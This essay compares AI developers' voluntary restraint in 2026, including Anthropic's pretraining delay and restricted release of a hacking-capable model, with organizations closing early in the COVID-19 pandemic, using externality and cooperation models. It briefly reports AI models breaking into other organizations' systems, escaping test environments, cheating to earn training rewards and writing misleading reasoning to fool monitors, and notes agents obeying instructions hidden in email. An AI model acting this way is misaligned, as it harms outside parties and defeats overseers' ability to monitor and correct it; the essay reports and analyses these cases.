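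The pace of development was another warning. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The Associated Press reported these findings in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

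In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Praising the proposal was much easier for them than delaying a model would be. Employees of the frontier companies had also written an open letter asking for the ability to pace development. OpenAI, in a statement quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future."

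Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the November delay. The delay therefore seems more like the Ivy League's decision to cancel its basketball tournaments than the NBA's decision to suspend its season, which followed a positive test. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Anthropic, because its own models had already broken into other organizations' systems.

### What Anthropic did

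Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted better alignment, meaning that a model reliably acts as its developers intend, and better security for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it.

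Some news reports described all this as a pause in releasing one model, but Amodei announced several separate steps:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had found that they were not yet good enough for more capable models.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring.
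- It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
- For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer version of the 14-day wait. He proposes 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

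Anthropic had also begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as a voluntary commitment from September and notes that the White House accord then recommended similar steps across the industry. Anthropic was about two weeks ahead of the official advice.

### What the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, it gave up almost half of that lead by delaying. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay."

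Customers lost little. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and did not withdraw them.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay either. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19 after an initial offering that raised $81 billion, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. F5 Networks' share price fell when it closed its Seattle tower and postponed an investor event in March 2020. One day's trading is weak evidence of how caution affects a company's value. Nolan reports that rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and some buyers may have been reacting to those.

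### How much time it buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a model of how quickly AI could take over AI research. Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate what Anthropic's steps would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model for a separate calculation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

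| Step | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
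| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

In the first row, a six-week delay postpones later progress by an estimated two to three days. It would postpone progress by the full six weeks if all research stopped, but Anthropic's researchers keep working with the strong models they already have, and the model they begin training in January can include what they learn. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even twice that would be less than a week.

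A waiting period does more because it applies again to each new model. With $n$ more generations of models and a wait of $w$ days for each, the total postponement is at most

$$D_{\max} = n \times w$$

The mathematician Olle Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude, so a 14-day wait for each would cause a postponement of at most 84 days. The postponement would be that long only if research stopped completely during every wait. Gould and Bostock arrive at 37 days because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

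The estimates in the table all rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they are not independent. They also assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has adopted its wait as an experiment. They are still a useful check on Amodei's aim. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, while a 60-day rule would provide about a third of a year.

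The number of days gained is only one way to judge the delay. Anthropic said it was delaying to secure its weights and improve alignment. If it uses the six weeks well, the next model could be harder to steal and safer to use, whenever it arrives. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether this has happened. Lifland also sees some value in practicing a waiting period before one is badly needed.

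### Whether slowing down is enough

Amodei and these critics disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. He considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build such AI first and its benefits are large. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland believes reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

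Neither side can show how long it will take to solve the remaining safety problems. A slower race among American companies might be enough if the work takes only another year or so, but if it takes a decade, no company or country can provide that time alone, and a six-week delay makes almost no difference.

Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

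Karpf objects to any self-regulation by the industry, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Amodei, wanted to slow. Amodei has not asked for self-regulation alone, since his November essay is largely a proposal for legislation that would let government block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model. Until such a law exists, he and his colleagues decide how long Anthropic waits.

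### Staff doubts and looser promises

Some people inside AI companies think their employers are not cautious enough. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in some internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models.

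The sources described two technical difficulties. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models now write out less of it, and some have produced misleading reasoning that would satisfy a human monitor.

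The report doesn't show how common these views are, because it gives no number beyond "many" and its sources were anonymous. But it suggests that the people closest to the evidence were more worried than the companies' release schedules implied. Researchers who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us," and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

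Anthropic's second point applies to its own pause on general releases. The pause can keep criminals from using an unreleased model, but the model can still break out of a test environment. Unreleased models caused some of the year's most serious incidents, including the Hugging Face hack.

Before the warnings of 2026, developers had also been loosening the promises in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions each level of capability requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

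Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a 2023 commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. According to Time magazine, the company would now delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The November delay is consistent with the weaker policy. Anthropic was ahead, at least in Karpf's view, and it slowed down. But the 2023 policy would have required a pause once certain conditions were met, while pausing is now largely a matter of judgment. State laws do little to change this, because California and New York require developers to publish a framework but let them write it themselves.

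### Withholding a dangerous skill

Developers have also restricted particular abilities, especially hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, under Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to dozens of organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

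California's SB 53 was already in force but did not require a limited release. Restricting the model cost Anthropic the credits and whatever it could have earned by selling the model openly. The benefit is harder to measure because prevented attacks can't be counted. According to Rojas, Anthropic listed a later version, Mythos 5.2, among its publicly available models by December, so defenders had about seven months' head start with models of this family.

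When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to reduce the model's hacking skill. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the change removed about a sixth of the improvement.

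The modest result suggests that a model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary material about programming and networks. Filtering was also Moonshot's last good opportunity to limit the skill. On November 4, the company published the model's weights, after which anyone could download them and train the model further on the missing material. The filtering does not seem to have hurt the model much in other ways. In early December, it led the models with public weights on the tester Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

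### Cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI each learned, from tests of models they had not released, that some cryptography in wide use online has weaknesses. Both companies say they promptly told the American government. The government reportedly asked the companies for more restraint than they announced.

On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true if the weaknesses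 are serious but take time to exploit.

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg summarized the story under the title *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. If the report is right, the request was official advice, like Santa Clara County's recommendation against large gatherings in March 2020.

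The companies responded on December 5 with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. They did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This newer kind of encryption is designed to resist quantum computers and uses different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect it. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (Johnson, 2026) concluded that a collapse of encryption was not imminent.

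The companies found the problem and told the government, which consulted them "on what to disclose and when" before giving the first public warning. Similarly, in March 2020, Microsoft knew about King County's advice on remote work before the public did. In both cases, the order of the public announcements is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

The NSA, however, seems to have wanted more caution about continuing the research than the companies did. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American companies are not the only ones looking. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who also argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. This is a reasonable argument for studying the weaknesses, but a less convincing reason to reject a small team, which could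 do the same work with fewer chances of a leak. The companies may have partly adopted that idea by restricting access.

### Insurers

Insurers often refuse to cover a new danger before any law requires them to act. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion could apply to almost any use of AI by the customer. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

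The insurers worried more about thousands of claims at once than about one enormous claim. If many companies rely on the same model and it has a serious flaw, they may all suffer losses in the same week. Insurance works badly in that situation because it depends on most losses occurring at different times.

A pandemic creates the same problem, and insurers had prepared for that early too. In 2006, after the SARS outbreak, the organization that drafted standard American policies wrote an exclusion for losses caused by viruses and bacteria. When restaurants and theaters claimed for lost business in 2020, many found that their policies contained this exclusion, which left them to bear the loss.

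An insurer that excludes AI from its policies loses some premiums and does nothing directly to make AI safer. A company that can no longer insure a risky use of AI may decide against it, but one that doesn't read its policy carefully may carry on without cover.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of very powerful AI in time. It suggests that insurers, investors and large purchasers include safety criteria in their contracts and reviews, so that developers with better practices get better terms. This is more useful than a blanket insurance exclusion, which treats careful and careless companies alike.

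The RAND researchers based their proposals on a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a scenario. These methods are a reasonable way to find out what businesses could do under existing law, but they don't provide evidence that many will do it.

### Employers and AI agents

Employers have restricted AI mainly to protect their own data. OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can operate a person's computer, spread quickly among software engineers in January 2026, and several technology companies restricted its use within weeks. Wired reported in February that a Meta executive had told his team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The head of Massive, a small internet company, warned his staff about it before any of them had installed it.

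No law required these bans, and they caused little disruption because hardly anyone's work depended on the program yet. The danger was also easy to understand. An agent that can read and act on a person's email may obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a message. Valere, a software company, first banned OpenClaw, then let its research team test the program on an old computer so it could learn about the tool without exposing its clients' information.

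Bans like these resemble F5's decision to close its tower over a possible exposure. In both cases, a manager who sees a danger to the company can act within hours and reverse the decision a week later. The bans are less like a developer's decision to delay a model, because the employer that gives up the tool also avoids the harm.

Cibralic and colleagues suggest a more lasting minimum standard for companies that use AI. An executive should be responsible for the company's use of AI, the company should keep a list of its uses ranked by risk, and people should be able to override the system where the consequences are serious. They also want employers to plan to retrain and reassign workers whose jobs change, which costs much more than banning a program.

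### A conference changes its rules

The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, decided that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important questions without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, they limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee calls the rules experimental.

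No government was likely to regulate submissions to a computer science conference, so acting ahead of the law means little here. The case is more useful as an example of how quickly a small organization can respond when it controls its own rules. The burden falls mainly on authors, who must make a video and publicly put their names to unfinished work.

The rules did not keep the number of papers down, although the committee had planned for a surge in submissions. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions, so reviewers had about twice as many papers to read. There might have been even more without the limit, and the videos may still help reviewers recognize authors who do not understand their own papers.

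## Why the early movers moved, and whether AI developers have the same reasons

The organizations that stopped early in March 2020 usually had little to lose by stopping, or had just learned of an infection that would have disrupted their work anyway. Good expert advice seems to have mattered less. Frontier developers know more about AI than any league or employer knew about the virus, but they can lose customers if they delay, and a dangerous model would mostly harm people outside the company. Developers therefore have weaker reasons to stop early, unless their rivals stop too or the danger becomes hard to deny.

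### Six points of comparison

Cheltenham is in the table as an organizer that did not stop.

| | NBA | Microsoft | University of Washington | Cheltenham Festival | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Players, fans and people they meet | Staff and people they meet | Mostly older staff and residents | Spectators and people they meet | Mostly outsiders |
| Cost of stopping | About $300 million at the gate for a lost season | Little lost work | Two weeks of teaching online | Income from 250,000 admissions | Six weeks of a lead measured in months |
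| Visible trigger | A player's positive test | Local deaths and county advice | County advice | None | No single incident, according to the company |
| Access to expertise | A virologist as adviser | Local projections and health officials | Its own virology laboratory | Mainly government guidance | Its own researchers and outside evaluators |
| Agreement among rivals | One commissioner for 30 teams | Daily calls with other employers | None, but others soon followed | One racing authority, which followed the government | None on delaying |
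| Pressure from staff or participants | Players' union ready to demand a stop | Little reported | Petition with 26,000 signatures | Little reported | Open letter from staff at several companies |

Cost is the explanation that best fits the order in which organizations acted. Microsoft and the University of Washington could continue remotely, and both acted within two days of King County's advice. Twitter, which had already been preparing for remote work, acted before any such advice. The NBA and the Premier League had far more to lose by stopping, and both kept playing until someone tested positive. Cost does not explain everything, since Costco was slow to send even its office staff home.

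The positive tests also put teams in quarantine, which made it hard for the leagues to keep playing. An AI developer can still train and sell models the day after one of its models breaks into another company's systems. A COVID-19 test also gives a fairly clear result, whereas finding that a model can hack does not show how likely the model is to cause a disaster.

Expertise alone did little to make organizations act early. The NBA met its adviser six weeks before it acted on crowds, Costco had access to the same projections as Microsoft, and universities with medical schools did not move online significantly earlier than others. This is discouraging for AI, because frontier developers compare most favorably with the organizations of 2020 in their expertise.

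Agreement among rivals made it easier for them to act together, though it could also hold back a team like the Wizards. No one can stop all AI developers in one evening the way Adam Silver suspended the NBA season.

Pressure from students and employees is harder to assess. The petition at the University of Washington probably mattered less than the county's advice. AI researchers may have more influence than students, because their employers would struggle to replace them.

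These are mostly well-known cases, and the six features overlap, so the comparison cannot show how much each one contributed.

### An externality in numbers

Harm to outsiders, an externality, can lead an organization to wait too long before stopping. Suppose, with invented figures, that cancelling a game costs a league $1 million. If the game causes an outbreak, the league loses $10 million and other people lose $30 million. Let $p$ be the probability that the game causes an outbreak. In millions of dollars, a league that counts only its own losses cancels when

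$$10p > 1, \quad \text{so } p > 10\%$$

If it counted everyone's losses, it would cancel when

$$(10 + 30)p > 1, \quad \text{so } p > 2.5\%$$

At a risk of 5%, the league expects to lose $500,000 by playing, which is less than the $1 million cost of cancelling, so it plays. Everyone together, including the league, expects to lose $2 million, twice the cost of cancelling. If a player then tests positive and the risk rises to 30%, the league expects to lose $3 million by playing, so it cancels. A league that cared only about itself would make the same decision, even though cancelling might look public-spirited.

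The example also suggests why so many organizations moved soon after official advice. Advice gives them information about the risk, but it can also lower the cost of stopping, because customers and investors are less likely to think the organization is panicking. If advice halved the league's cost of cancelling, its threshold would fall from 10% to 5%.

An AI developer deciding whether to delay a model might face figures like these, which are also invented:

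| | League | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of stopping | $1 million | $100 million |
| Business lost to a rival | None | $400 million |
| Harm to itself if things go wrong | $10 million | $5 billion |
| Harm to others if things go wrong | $30 million | $95 billion |
| Risk at which it stops | 10% | 10% |
| Risk at which stopping is worthwhile for everyone | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The developer loses $500 million by delaying and $5 billion in a disaster, so, like the league, it waits until the risk passes 10%. But the $400 million it loses to the rival is not a loss to society if the rival serves those customers equally well. Delay then costs society $100 million and a disaster costs it $100 billion, so delay is justified once the risk passes 0.1%. The developer therefore waits until the risk is 100 times the level that would justify delay, compared with four times for the league.

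If every rival agreed to the same delay, the developer would keep its customers, and its threshold would fall to 2%. That would still be much too high, because the agreement would not make any company responsible for the $95 billion of harm to outsiders. Customers would also lose something by waiting, which would raise the 0.1% somewhat.

Real organizations care somewhat about other people, which lowers their thresholds. But the example also assumes that a delay removes the danger. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model during the delay, even a developer that cared about everyone equally might see little point in waiting. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* attributes a similar objection to the writer Scott Alexander, who worried that criticism would mostly discourage the most careful companies, so that "the reckless ones will get there first."

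### How much of the harm was external

Some economists think that private parties already bore more of the harm from COVID-19 than the example implies. Leeson and Rouanet (2021), in *Externality and COVID-19*, point out that risky behavior partly limits itself. A healthy person who goes to a crowded bar risks infection, and the risk grows as the disease spreads, so many people cut back on such outings without a government order. A factory that pollutes a pond, by contrast, saves money by doing so, and its costs do not rise as the pond gets dirtier. They concede that the risk of infection does not restrain a selfish person who is already infected.

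Leeson and Rouanet also point out that most places where people meet have owners. A shop that feels unsafe loses customers, so its owner has a reason to require masks or limit numbers. A customer who knows the rules and goes in anyway has accepted the remaining risk in return for something, such as lower prices. They distinguish this "on-site" risk from "cross-site" harm, which falls on people whom customers later meet elsewhere. Owners have much less reason to prevent cross-site harm, and Leeson and Rouanet accept that it provides the best externality-based argument for government action.

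Leeson and Rouanet argue that the external cost of an infection risk cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest way to avoid it. If a hazmat suit would protect someone with certainty, other people cannot impose a cost on that person greater than that of wearing the suit. They use this argument against *COVID-19 infection externalities*, in which Bethune and Korinek estimated that people value the cost of their own infection at about $80,000, while the cost to society is about $286,000.

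The argument about owners works only if visitors know the risk they are accepting. Leeson and Rouanet make an exception for fraud, but visitors' ignorance can have the same effect. The 18,203 spectators in Oklahoma City presumably did not know that a player was waiting for a test result.

Most of the harm from basketball crowds probably occurred outside the arenas. The study of American arenas implies 50 to 60 deaths per game, with an average audience of about 18,000. If one infection in 200 was fatal, 55 deaths would require 11,000 infections, or more than half the crowd. Unless the study greatly overestimates the deaths, most of those who died must have caught the virus later from spectators or from people the spectators had infected.

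The hazmat argument is least convincing for people who could not control their contact with others. A nursing home resident could not avoid the staff, and a cashier could not avoid customers without quitting.

Private caution also tended to come too late. Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, modeled people who care only about themselves but understand the risks. The model predicts 1,925,000 American deaths by July 1, 2020 if nobody changes behavior and 564,000 if people protect only themselves. This is good evidence that self-interest can prevent many deaths, which is why Leeson and Rouanet cite the study. But people in the model cut back on activity only once their own risk becomes noticeable, whereas the best policy reduces activity immediately. With that policy starting on March 13, the model predicts 5,500 deaths by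 July, compared with the 129,000 that occurred. The figure of 5,500 assumes a nearly perfect government, so it is less believable than the difference in timing.

In the St. Louis Fed's *Should Social Distancing Be Mandatory during a Pandemic?* (2020), the economist Guillaume Vandenbroucke explains the delay. If everyone keeps apart early, fewer people are infectious later and the economy can reopen sooner. One person's caution makes almost no difference to the reopening date, so people who think only of themselves ignore this benefit. A national league has more influence, and the NBA's suspension may have changed behavior far beyond its arenas, but the league received only a small part of that benefit.

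The distinction between on-site and cross-site harm is useful for AI too. A company that buys access to a model can compare developers, negotiate terms or decide not to use it. But Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk from the unreleased OpenAI model that hacked it. Leeson and Rouanet accept that private rules handle this kind of cross-site harm badly. Outsiders also often have no easy way to protect themselves, although Anthropic tried to help by giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

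### How much time a gradual takeoff would give

In her 2020 post *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna argued that if governments ignored cheap precautions against a danger that was widely recognized and easy to picture, they are unlikely to do better with one that is harder to understand. Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing, and most did not, even though experts had warned for years about a coronavirus outbreak.

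Governments had also learned from SARS, but some of those lessons were less useful against the new virus, partly because people without symptoms could spread it. Krakovna expects a similar problem if developers learn to control weaker AI systems and then build stronger ones that behave differently. Krakovna also warns that anyone who acts before there is a consensus may seem to be overreacting, while those who dismiss the danger seem prudent. F5 Networks seemed to have overreacted when its employee tested negative and its share price fell.

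Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that the pandemic was a poor guide to a gradual takeoff. Most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was probably too slow for COVID-19, but Shah expected there to be several years to make the important decisions about AI. Developers could also study failures in weaker systems and prevent dangerous ones from being built, whereas governments could not stop a new disease from appearing.

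Shah also argued at first that the pandemic had raised more new problems than AI safety would. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, replied that many of the failures in 2020, such as waiting weeks to impose lockdowns, involved simple and familiar problems. Shah accepted that this weakened the argument about new problems but stood by the other two arguments.

The disagreement depends largely on how long a gradual takeoff lasts and whether anyone uses the time. Six years after the exchange, binding American rules for frontier developers still dealt mostly with disclosure, which suggests that having years to act is not enough. Shah had acknowledged part of this problem, which is that without a specific crisis there may be nothing to push institutions to decide quickly. But the most alarming incidents came only in 2026, so governments had less reason to act before then.

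Shah's optimism was also fairly modest. He was willing to defend a chance of human extinction in a gradual takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if making it safe proved impossible. AI developers are rivals and have no such agreement.

Arnold expected technology companies to make many decisions, at least if things went reasonably well. Arnold predicted that about two years before the main transition, several companies would have similar technology, and that some would be suitably cautious, as New Zealand and Singapore were in the pandemic, while others would be unable to slow down. The prediction has held up fairly well, since Anthropic delayed a model while OpenAI described pacing as a future need.

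The comparison with New Zealand is too hopeful in one respect. New Zealand could protect its own people by closing its borders even while other countries did badly, but a cautious AI company cannot protect itself, its staff or its customers from a rival's dangerous model.

In a later comment on the post, Krakovna noted that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, and took this as a sign that institutions can improve with practice. This supports practicing a delay while the stakes are low, although the improvement may not carry over to a danger that looks different.

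### Whether companies can lead

In a 2018 talk, the governance researcher Jade Leung argued that AI companies were better placed than states to lead the early governance of AI, because technology changes faster than laws, governments lack technical expertise, and large companies already operate across borders. Leung's argument relied on companies' self-interest rather than their kindness. Acting early can help them avoid costly regulation, and a backlash from employees or the public can hurt profits. Companies also need a stable world to sell things in, so a disaster large enough to destroy markets would harm them.

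Leung's best example is DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order began voluntarily screening customers for malicious intent, and the practice became American policy a couple of years later. But screening orders is probably much cheaper than delaying a company's main product, and a company loses little by turning away a would-be terrorist. Screening is closer to Microsoft's decision to send staff home than to the NBA's decision to stop playing.

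The argument about avoiding regulation also depends on companies expecting regulation, so it was stronger when they feared strict federal rules than after the White House told them in September 2026 to police themselves. Leung did not think companies could do everything, because they cannot pass laws and often need outsiders to check that they keep their promises. Asked about companies that care less about safety, Leung said that "they can get away with it."

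*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, explains why AI companies may have too little reason to invest in safety. Customers cannot easily tell whether a model is safe, so they may not pay more for a safer one. Much of the harm falls on people who are not customers, and a disaster could cost more than the company can pay. Competition adds to the problem, because if one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals are more likely to finish behind it and so have a reason to cut theirs. The paper calls this a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them took care, but each gains by taking less.

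Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation and liability already make selling unsafe drugs expensive.

They describe a company's choice with a simple formula. Suppose it believes that a rival will take care with probability $p$. It does better by taking care itself if

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d$$

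Here $a$ is what the company gains if both take care, and $b$ is what it gains if it alone takes care. If it cuts corners, it gains $c$ when the rival takes care and $d$ when the rival cuts corners too. The five ways to encourage cooperation follow from the formula: raise trust (higher $p$), make mutual care more valuable (higher $a$), reduce the loss from being the only careful company (higher $b$), reduce the gain from exploiting a careful rival (lower $c$), and reduce the gain when both cut corners (lower $d$).

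For example, let $a = 10$, $b = 2$, $c = 8$ and $d = 5$, again with invented figures. The company takes care only if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will. If outside auditors would expose a cheat and reduce $c$ to 6, the threshold falls to about 43%. If being first is so valuable that $c$ rises to 12, the company won't take care even if it is certain that its rival will.

The calls in Seattle raised $p$ because each employer could hear what the others planned. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies now work in the opposite direction, by making some precautions depend partly on what rivals do. These terms protect a careful company from being left behind, but rivals can also learn from them that its caution is conditional. Seattle's employers could agree to send people home without harming their customers, whereas an agreement among AI companies to delay products might violate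 antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from colluding.

Askell and colleagues give some reasons for hope. Companies racing through many generations of models have repeated chances to reward a rival's caution or respond when a rival isn't cautious. Being first may also matter less than companies think, because followers can copy a leader's work and avoid its mistakes. And industries have sometimes regulated themselves. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary program, possibly because a federal regulator can penalize nuclear companies that ignore the inspection body. This suggests that companies lead best when a government is ready to enforce what they agree to.

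### Comparing AI with February 2020

In February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI writing company OthersideAI, published an essay on X called *Something Big Is Happening*. It compared that month with February 2020, when most Americans had barely noticed the virus. According to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, the essay had 65 million views within about two days. In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik described Shumer's view that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much larger. Malik disliked the writing but agreed that changes in coding would spread to other professions.

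Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects that infections follow a logistic curve, which flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. If $N$ is the number of infections so far, $K$ the ceiling and $r$ the initial growth rate, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

When infections have reached 1% of their ceiling, their growth rate is still 99% of what it was at the start, so knowing that they would eventually level off didn't help anyone decide whether to hold a basketball game in March 2020. Coogan also thinks AI has far more room to grow than the virus did, so the shape of the curve is a weak reason to reject the comparison.

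His point about bottlenecks is better. AI may transform programming well before it changes surgery or teaching, which would give many people time to adjust. Pavón similarly objects in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches most people through purchasing decisions, regulation, liability rules and slow-moving organizations. Pavón adds that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal experience.

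These are good reasons to doubt that most jobs will change within weeks. They are less reassuring about accidents, because a model can escape a test environment before any customer buys it. AI may also be harder to slow inside the companies that build it, where fewer institutions can delay it.

AI may also put jobs at risk in the opposite order from COVID. A commenter on Coogan's article calls AI "reverse COVID" because hands-on work is safer than computer work. The engineers who could protect themselves in 2020 by working from home may be among the first affected by AI.

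In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) worry more about the reaction. They argue that opening with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that fear leads to bad laws and missed opportunities. They also think many of the panicked reactions of 2020 were excessive even for a pandemic. Their warning is fair, since acting early on a false alarm does harm. Their other main argument, that AI is a tool people direct for themselves, looked weaker by September, after models had entered other organizations' systems without permission.

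Shumer was mainly warning people about their own jobs and savings. Those people have strong private reasons to prepare, much as a healthy person had reasons to avoid a crowded bar in March 2020. The comparison to the pandemic is weaker evidence of whether an AI developer will give up business to protect strangers.

### The case for early restraint and the case against expecting it

One reason to expect AI developers to act early is that they are often the only ones able to see the danger. Health officials in 2020 could order tests, but an unreleased model is visible mainly to its developer and the few evaluators it lets in. Only a handful of companies lead the field, so they need fewer promises from one another than the hundreds of universities that moved online in March 2020. They also face the same decision with each new model, so they can build trust gradually. Anthropic has already delayed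 a model without a government order, and investors did not punish it. If one more large company did the same, waiting would become easier for the rest, just as suspending play became easier for the other leagues after the NBA did it, and they followed within a day or two.

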